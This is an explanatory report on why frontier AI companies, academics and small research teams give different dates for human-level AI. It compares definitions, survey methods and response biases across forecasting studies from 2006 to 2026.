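# Why large AI companies, universities and small research teams expect human-level AI at different times

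## What is being forecast, and by whom

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Most companies trying to build it call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Executives, academics and professional forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, and those estimates affect how urgently governments and developers treat the safety problems it would bring. The estimates differ by decades, even among people who read the same papers.

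Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* reports that by 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "confident" of very powerful capabilities within two to three years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave three to five years for AGI. Surveys of wider groups give much later dates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, regularly polls researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest of these polls, conducted in December 2024, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on a standing panel in spring 2026 chose 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century.

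Some of this disagreement corresponds to where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will come to do AI research. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. In polls reported in NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of Anthropic's employees thought AI would make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), on the first rounds of the same expert panel, reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. "Industry"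 is a broad category, though, and may hide differences between the few leading companies and the rest.

Before blaming the employer for a gap between two dates, it helps to check that both dates refer to the same event.

### Five definitions

Often they do not. These are the definitions behind most of the published numbers:

- OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", in the wording that Hastings-Woodhouse quotes.
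- The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel a stricter version of AGI. The system must be commercially available. It must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the AI Impacts term. It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put it to their respondents.
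- Full automation of labour (FAOL) comes from the same surveys. It arrives when machines could carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.
- Powerful AI is Anthropic's term. Amodei compares it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a great many copies of a very able system doing research and development.

A hypothetical AI system receives a question in machine learning, designs the experiments, runs them for three weeks and writes up a result as good as a strong professional's. It does other desk jobs equally well, but it costs ten times a researcher's salary and cannot perform surgery or drive a truck.

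The system plausibly counts as AGI under OpenAI's definition, which has no price limit, depending on how much economically valuable work is physical. It also fits Amodei's description of powerful AI. It does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because it costs ten times as much as human labour and the limit is five times. Nor does it qualify as HLMI or FAOL, because it costs more than a person and cannot operate on a patient.

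If the running cost then falls below a researcher's salary, the system meets the Institute's definition only if its maker sells it, because the Institute counts only commercial systems. HLMI has no such condition. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so a system kept in-house could still qualify if it met the other conditions.

A system can also pass a test for AGI without being able to run a research project. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the AGI definition on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, for leaving out long-running independent work and original scientific insight. A model could meet that definition and still fail at most remote jobs. Even "running a research project" covers two abilities, having good research ideas and carrying them out, and a machine that needs a person to choose its projects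 is useful but hardly "unaided". Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between these abilities, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

Definitions that look nearly identical can produce very different dates. The December 2024 survey answers gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, although Grace and colleagues point out that the two should arrive close together because occupations consist of tasks. Part of the 56-year gap may come from how the survey words its questions.

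Part of the gap between a chief executive's date and a survey's date exists because the two dates refer to different things, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. Field and colleagues gave every participant the same definitions as each term came up, and the company researchers and academics still diverged. This is evidence of a real difference in outlook, though it concerns how clear the path looks, not how many years it will take. The sample was also small and non-random, with 25 of the 182 people invited accepting.

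### What a median timeline is

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, usually stated as the year by which the forecaster thinks it is 50% likely. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070 has a median timeline of 2040, but would be only mildly surprised if human-level AI arrived in 2033 or 2060.

There are two common ways to get from individuals to a group. The simpler is to line up everyone's 50% years and take the middle one. Grace and colleagues do something more elaborate. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points. The curve F(t) gives that person's probability that HLMI is feasible by year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

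F_group(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The group's timeline is the year in which F_group reaches one half.

Either method produces one number, and groups with very different views can produce the same one. Suppose half of a group is sure human-level AI will arrive around 2030 and the other half is sure it will arrive around 2070. The group's average probability curve rises to 50% in the early 2030s and then stays flat for more than thirty years. Its midpoint could fall almost anywhere on that flat stretch, at a date nobody in the group believes in, and one person switching from one date to the other could move it by decades.

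Forecasts vary widely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A chief executive who expects it in 2027 is therefore 20 years ahead of the survey's midpoint, but still within the range that respondents took seriously. The published error band around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues caution that this is because more people answered, which makes the estimate of the average more precise, and not because individual forecasts converged.

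Experts also disagree on narrower questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%. The disagreement is even clearer in a small October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In it, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The median of all 103 answers falls in the three-to-five-year range, which fewer than one in five researchers chose.

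The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of roughly 40%, which pushes the even-odds year into the later 2050s. This is approximate, because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply, but comparing the unadjusted 2050 figure with the AI Impacts figure of 2042 understates the gap between the two groups.

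### The institutions

Five kinds of organisation employ most of the people whose forecasts appear in this debate.

- Frontier AI companies train the most capable general models. Field and colleagues count five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their list has no Chinese company on it.
- Other corporate laboratories do AI research inside large technology firms without training models at that level.
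- University groups consist of professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, who build their careers on publishing.
- Small start-ups include a recent wave of "neolabs", which are betting on approaches that they think OpenAI and Anthropic have missed, as The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* explains.
- Non-profits study AI from outside. METR, for example, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

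The surveys do not reach these groups equally. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at six conferences and journals, where the frontier companies now publish less. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at those companies are probably under-represented. Headlines about what "AI researchers" expect therefore mostly reflect the views of researchers who still publish.

People also change jobs, so someone labelled "academic" or "industry" at the time of an interview may have formed their opinion while working elsewhere. Four of the 25 interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues had left a frontier company, and their views on the path ahead were mixed.

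### Headcount, funding and access

"Large" and "small" are ambiguous here because they can refer to how many people an organisation employs, how much money it has, or what its researchers can run and see. These usually go together, but not always.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a company that is a small research team by headcount but not by funding. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, founded it in 2024, and it has not yet sold a product. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and a valuation of $30 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employed more than 1,000 people, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. By August 2026 it had just over 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, or nearly $140 million per employee, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary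 language model* (2026). Anthropic already had about 3,000 staff in December 2025, according to Shibu's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025).

An AI company can be worth tens of billions of dollars, as Safe Superintelligence is, and still have far less computing power than it plans to use. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that the company had been developing its systems on Google's chips, and that in July 2026 Nvidia took a stake that came with access to Nvidia's newest computing platform. The company says the deal will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports.

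Forecasters also differ in their access to unreleased models. Anthropic's employees have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before the public can, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which relays Business Insider. Rival start-ups cannot buy this early access, however much venture capital they raise. Outsiders sometimes get limited access, as when METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark in May 2026. The gap may widen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

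### Four explanations

Forecasts could depend on where the forecaster works for several reasons. Insiders at AI companies may see more, so their earlier dates may rest on better evidence. Employers and funders may also reward different forecasts, with investors favouring bold promises and academic reviewers favouring doubt. People who expect AGI soon may choose to work for the companies building it, which could produce the pattern without anyone changing their mind. Finally, large and small organisations may be betting on different methods. Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an "age of scaling", when more data and chips were enough, to an "age of research" that depends on new ideas.

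All four explanations can be partly true, even of one person. A doctoral student who already expects AGI by 2030 may join a frontier company for that reason. The student may then see unreleased models that strengthen the belief, hold shares that gain value if investors come to agree, and work every day on the method that the forecast assumes.

The explanations lead to different predictions, so it is useful to distinguish headcount, funding and access. If inside knowledge leads people to predict earlier dates, forecasts should depend on access to the leading models, and a well-funded start-up without that access should have no special reason to expect AGI early. If investor pressure is the cause, the same start-up should give forecasts much like OpenAI's, whatever its size.

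## Surveys up to 2019: small groups working on general AI expected it soonest

In recent years, the leaders of the largest AI companies have tended to predict the earliest dates for human-level AI. Between 2009 and 2013, the earliest predictions came from a small community of researchers who wanted to build general intelligence directly, while most AI researchers worked on narrower problems such as playing Go or reading mammograms. This community used the name AGI for its field and its conferences. Its forecasts and the mainstream ones from that period are now useful only as a record of what each group expected.

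### The AGI-09 conference

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the field's conference in Washington in March 2009. The participants worked in these places:

- Eleven were in academia (six doctoral students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar).
- Three led research at independent AI research organisations, and three more did so at information technology organisations.
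- Two were researchers at major corporations.
- One was an administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney.

Participants estimated when AI would reach several milestones, including passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass as a person. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives their median dates for that test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The median date for a 50% chance of Nobel-quality research was 2045.

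Mainstream researchers had given very different answers three years earlier. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The two polls are not strictly comparable, because simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than holding a convincing conversation, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

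AI Impacts warns that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably unusually optimistic about it. The survey also cannot reliably show how forecasts differ between kinds of employer, because most of its categories contain only one to three people.

The AGI-09 participants did not think their field needed much money. When asked to imagine funding of $100 billion a year (a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms), they changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and some feared that the extra funding would leave scholars chasing money and doing administration. Goertzel and colleagues argue that these answers were probably sincere, since the participants stood to gain most from extra funding. This argument is fair for the funding answers, but it does not apply to the early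 dates, which could help a small field attract support.

Some of the same people attended a 2011 conference in Oxford, where 35 participants gave a later median of 2050 for human-level AI. Anders3 (2011) reported in a blog post on the results that there were no real differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics. According to the report by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, the survey form also asked what type of organisation would reach human-level AI first, with options including industry, academia, government and "small independent group or individual".

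### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers, ran a larger survey with four separate groups. They counted AI as human-level once it could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. They called this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the same name that AI Impacts later used for a much stricter standard. These are the median dates:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
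|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: participants at two Oxford conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| PT-AI: participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100: the most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

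The AGI group expected a 50% chance of human-level AI eight to ten years sooner than the other groups did. The groups roughly agreed on how soon it might conceivably arrive, giving almost the same dates for a 10% chance. The AGI group also gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching human level, compared with 50% to 60% in the other groups.

A ten-year gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The mean date was 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most cited authors. The medians are a better guide because the form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raise the means.

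The paper and the results page on the survey's website, PT-AI, both give the most cited authors a median of 2050. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which draws on a 2014 book by Bostrom, gives 2040, the same as the AGI group's median. All three dates that AI Impacts lists for the most cited authors are identical to those for the whole sample, so someone may have copied the wrong row, and 2050 is probably right.

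People who find the question misguided may not answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer and got three replies, too few to show whether those who didn't answer would have given later dates.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents about their expertise and academic discipline but not about their employer. They also asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and found no relevant correlation between the answers and the dates respondents predicted. This is weak evidence against the idea that forecasts differ because people favor different methods, at least for the methods of that period.

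### Walsh's criticism

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that the largest group in this survey came from an AGI conference. Attendees might well be predisposed to expect early dates, and they were also the most willing to reply. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of most cited authors. The combined median of 2040 seems to result from this mix of respondents, since it matches the AGI group's median and is at least eight years earlier than any other group's.

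In early 2017 Walsh surveyed three new groups using the same definition. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among 200 authors from two mainstream AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among non-experts, who were readers of an online article about a poker-playing program.

Walsh's results support his criticism only in part. Without the AGI group, the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey would fall between 2048 and 2050, still more than a decade earlier than the median for Walsh's AI experts. Part of the remaining gap may come from the answer format. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year, while Walsh offered a short list with no options between 2050 and 2075. He estimated his medians of 2061 and 2065 by interpolating between those two years, so no respondent could have chosen either one.

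Walsh also describes a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, who suspected the same bias. Of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years and 25% said never. The poll shows caution among senior researchers, but its results can't be compared directly with forecasts of human-level AI because superintelligence is a higher bar. Walsh's own survey compared researchers in different fields, and experts with the public, but it did not compare universities with companies.

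### Turning public statements into years

AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in a collection of published predictions belonging to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the forecasters by occupation and compares the predictions made since 2000. The median predicted year was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The two groups of researchers differed by about five years among their most optimistic members and by at least 60 years among their least optimistic.

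Few of these people had given a probability for a particular year, so AI Impacts (2015) translated each statement into one or both of two claims: a year by which the person thought human-level AI less likely than not, and the earliest year by which they thought it more likely than not. The group medians use the second claim. If someone said that AI would "not be here by 2080", AI Impacts took this to mean that AI was less likely than not to exist by 2080. Such a statement does not show when the speaker thought AI would become likely.

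Forecasts that the World Economic Forum (2018) published a few years later show how much judgement it takes to code predictions as dates. Kenneth Stanley, of the University of Central Florida and Uber AI Labs, said "between 20 and 2,000 years". Marek Rosa said he had no idea which year, but would choose ten years if he had to. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers behind the AGI-09 survey, named 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and joked that he would delay AI until then for the sake of the party. Anyone coding these statements could put Stanley anywhere from 2038 to 4018, and would have to decide whether Goertzel's joke is a forecast.

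The predictions were also made over a span of at least 12 years, which complicates the comparison. A prediction of "in 30 years" counts as 2031 if made in 2001, but as 2042 if made in 2012. If AGI researchers made more of their statements early in the period, this would partly explain why their predicted dates are earlier. People who volunteer a forecast may also be unusual. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, surveys produce medians roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements do.

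Errors in individual entries matter less. When AI Impacts corrected the data, the mean forecast across the whole collection moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. A consistent bias in how the coders read vague statements, however, would shift the medians too.

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is in the same direction as Müller and Bostrom's results, so the order of the groups is more believable than the exact years. AI Impacts suggests that some groups may have better information, or that some may be biased, for instance because optimists are more likely to enter a field. Futurists gave nearly the same median as AGI researchers, which is some evidence against the better-information explanation. These groupings don't directly show how forecasts differ by employer, because an AGI researcher could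 work at a university, a start-up or a large company.

Outsiders' views are less clear. Outsiders in the MIRI collection gave much later dates than AI researchers, while the non-experts in Walsh's survey gave much earlier ones. Walsh's non-experts had chosen to read an article about an AI victory at poker and then fill in the survey, so they were hardly typical of the public.

### The researcher surveys of 2016 and 2019

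Later surveys asked mainstream AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 122 years.

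*Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) gives a simple median of 2057 for the HLMI question in the form used by earlier surveys, whose medians were between 2035 and 2050. The later date is surprising after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, but Grace and colleagues had deliberately made the definition more demanding.

The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. When the survey asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked other respondents for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. When it asked about several specific occupations first and then about all occupations, the 50% date moved to 90 years away. Wording could therefore shift the answer by much more than the ten years separating AGI researchers from the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

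Grace and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted a respondent's date. Citation counts and seniority did not, but the region where someone had studied as an undergraduate did. The combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Many of those who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere to study or work, so this is not a comparison of Asian and American employers.

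Researchers from the two regions gave nearly the same forecasts for some concrete tasks. They differed by less than half a year on when AI could drive a truck, but by about ten years on when it could do a surgeon's job. They disagreed most about distant and abstract questions. The regional gap also matters when comparing employers, since two organisations could give different forecasts simply because their staff had studied in different places.

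Grace and colleagues did not test whether forecasts in the 2016 survey differed by type of employer. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, but the published regression covers only gender, citations, seniority, question wording and region.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did test it in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using a survey from late 2019 and early 2020. They contacted 2,652 researchers with papers at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and used forecasts from 296 of them. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. AI Impacts lists 2060 again for its 2022 survey.

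Respondents who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. Zhang and colleagues describe the Asia-educated group's timelines as 49% shorter, but the coefficient in their demographic regression, −0.472 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to about 38%. They caution that none of their significant results would survive a correction for testing many traits at once.

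Working in academia had no statistically significant effect. The regression on work background models the logarithm of the number of years until human-level AI, so a coefficient b for academic workplaces multiplies the expected wait by e^b:

e^0.087 ≈ 1.09

Academics therefore expected to wait about 9% longer than researchers outside academia, other things being equal. The standard error was 0.174, twice the estimate, which gives a 95% range from about 22% shorter to 53% longer. If researchers outside academia expected human-level AI in 40 years, academics with the same background could have expected it in 31 to 61 years. The survey found no clear difference between workplaces, but it was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

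The categories were also broad. Some respondents worked in both academia and industry, and "industry" would cover an author at a bank as well as one at DeepMind. Academics were also more likely to reply, making up 80% of respondents compared with 68% of a random sample of non-respondents. If academics did expect a 9% longer wait, their over-representation would have moved the headline date of 2060 by less than a year.

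## Surveys since 2022: how much the employer predicts

Surveys of AI researchers have become much larger since 2022, but they still show little about how forecasts vary by employer. None of the main ones breaks forecasts down by the employer's headcount or budget, so none can show whether people in large organisations expect human-level AI sooner than people in small ones. Several compare industry with academia and find small differences.

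The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked 4,260 researchers about their hopes and worries and whether they thought AGI was inevitable, but it did not ask for dates. The table lists it with the others. The years in the table are those by which each group gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Result on timing | Comparison by employer |
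|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | HLMI 2060, FAOL 2164 | None for dates |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI 2047, FAOL 2116 | Industry and academia, on AI's effects but not on dates |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 51% call AGI inevitable | Firms, universities and public sector, on attitudes |
| AI Impacts 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI 2042, FAOL 2098 | One date for the whole sample |
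| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Standing expert panel | AGI 2050, if it arrives this century | Professions, with no systematic difference in the 2025 rounds |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | 66% say AGI exists or will within five years | One figure for the whole sample |

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' 2022 survey reused almost all the questions from the 2016 survey, according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so the predicted dates from the two years are comparable. AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the previous year, and 17% replied. For 2023, it added researchers who had published at four more venues and offered each respondent $50, and 15% replied.

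The response rate was lower in December 2024. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or about 10%. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the organisation's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then jumped to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 2023 jump was probably caused by rapid progress since the 2022 survey, including the launch of ChatGPT. The wider range of venues does not explain it. Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI dates of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by about three months from those of respondents from the four new venues.

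Forecasts for concrete tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a task that people expect within ten years cannot move 13 years closer. But the difference also suggests that researchers do not work out their HLMI date by adding up the steps towards it. A date that isn't closely based on specific evidence could easily shift with the mood in a researcher's field or workplace.

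Because the change is so fast, it is also risky to compare figures from different years. AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers in September 2026. A chief executive in 2026 could predict an earlier date than the surveyed researchers did simply because the researchers answered before seeing the latest models.

### One survey, four dates

The 2023 survey produced at least four dates for human-level AI (2040, 2047, 2057 and 2116), depending on how AI Impacts put the question.

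The widest gap is between forecasts for HLMI, which is about tasks, and FAOL, which is about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and got 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI, with a combined date of 2047, and 774 for FAOL, with a combined date of 2116. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had much the same outlook, so the 69-year gap must come almost entirely from the questions.

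Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between two such similar events, but respondents read different things before answering each question. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were jobs in computing, mathematics and science. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

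The other two dates come from two different answer formats, and the choice of format had also affected the results in 2016. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three periods. Everyone read the same definition, but the first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline figure of 2047 combines the two.

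This 17-year difference is larger than any demographic difference in HLMI dates that Grace and colleagues report. The clearest of those is the 11-year difference between respondents who studied in Asia as undergraduates and everyone else. A poll that asks company staff for a year and a poll that asks academics for a probability could therefore produce dates more than a decade apart, even if the two groups held the same beliefs.

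### Industry compared with academia

After the 2023 survey, AI Impacts used public data to look up the workplaces of 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied, both groups chosen at random. Grace and colleagues then checked whether the traits they had recorded were associated with people's answers about HLMI, and found no statistically significant association for most of them. They mention gender and region of study as exceptions, but not employer, so any difference between industry and academia was probably too small for them to detect.

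However, they do not publish separate dates for the two sectors, and they could have missed a fairly large difference. Their comparison of HLMI dates by citation count includes only 229 people. If a fifth of a group that size worked in industry, the industry date would depend on about 46 answers.

The published comparison between industry and academia is about how good or bad HLMI would be. The median respondent in industry gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, and the median academic gave 10%. Both gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

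O'Donovan and colleagues compared sectors because they expected different incentives to produce different concerns. They found respondents through papers on an online preprint repository, which researchers in firms also use. Even so, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included both government and industry staff.

As expected, researchers in firms were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The two groups hardly differed on some other questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought that AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images.

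When asked for their single greatest worry about AI, 7% of researchers in firms named hype, compared with 4% of the others. Across the whole sample, hype was the main worry of 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable, and of only 2% of those who did. If most people in firms were confident that AGI was coming, worry about hype should therefore have been rarer there than in universities. This is only indirect evidence about their confidence, since the paper does not report how many people in each sector thought AGI inevitable. The question about inevitability also gave no definition of AGI and no deadline, so a respondent who expected AGI in 200 years could have agreed.

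Sociologists have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed, and O'Donovan and colleagues think their results fit this pattern. But their survey is a poor test of the pattern for AI timelines, because it did not separate the people who build frontier models, whose certainty is in question, from those who apply AI tools in other sciences.

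The lack of a clear difference between sectors seems to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The two findings are compatible if the frontier companies are unusual within industry. Suppose that one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier company and expects human-level AI 15 years sooner than everyone else does. The average for industry then moves only a year and a half earlier:

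0.1 × 15 years = 1.5 years

No survey so far could reliably detect a gap that small. Zhang and colleagues did publish an estimate for dates from their 2019 survey, but it was too imprecise to rule out differences many times larger.

### Other expert groups

In 2025, forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not differ systematically between professions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median panel member expected AI to have effects by 2040 comparable to those of a "technology of the century".

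The panel's date for AGI is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts respondents gave for HLMI, even before any adjustment for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The definitions suggest the opposite order, because HLMI includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit. The Institute's requirement that the system be on sale seems unlikely to explain the gap. It probably comes from who answered or how each organisation asked, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

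An earlier study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, found a large gap between kinds of forecaster, although it concerned risk and not dates. In 2022 its participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and about eight times as high, at 3%, among AI experts. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, industry and academia gave the same median. For extinction risk, a person's background in forecasting may matter more than the sector they work in.

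Forecasters with no employer in common also give early dates for AGI. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023. Metaculus uses an easier definition than AI Impacts does, so its date should be earlier, but people clearly don't need to work at an AI company to expect AGI soon.

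One of two smaller polls about methods went to members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and 475 responded. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

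Commentators sometimes treat the 76% figure as a forecast that AGI is far away. It isn't one, because a person can doubt current methods and still expect new ones soon. The October 2026 poll by Cybernews shows that many researchers do. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the 103 respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These two groups must overlap:

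52.4% + 66.0% − 100% = 18.4%

At least 19 of the 103 researchers thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it was here or at most five years away.

The Cybernews results need more caution than those of the larger surveys. Even if the respondents were a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ten points. If a third of them worked for companies, the margin for that group would be about 17 points, too wide for a useful comparison with university respondents. The poll also defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not trained for. The definition doesn't cover cost or physical work, which may be why more than a fifth of respondents thought AGI had already arrived.

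The nine-day poll may also have captured reactions to recent news along with settled opinion. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* notes that it took place amid growing tension over AI safety, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned and spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

### Who is missing

AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues, and Cybernews all looked for people who had written research papers, so they would not have invited an engineer who trains models at a frontier company but never publishes. Staff at small start-ups that keep their methods secret are just as hard to reach, so the surveys probably miss people at both the largest and the smallest employers.

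Industry researchers who do receive an invitation are less likely to reply than other invitees. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented.

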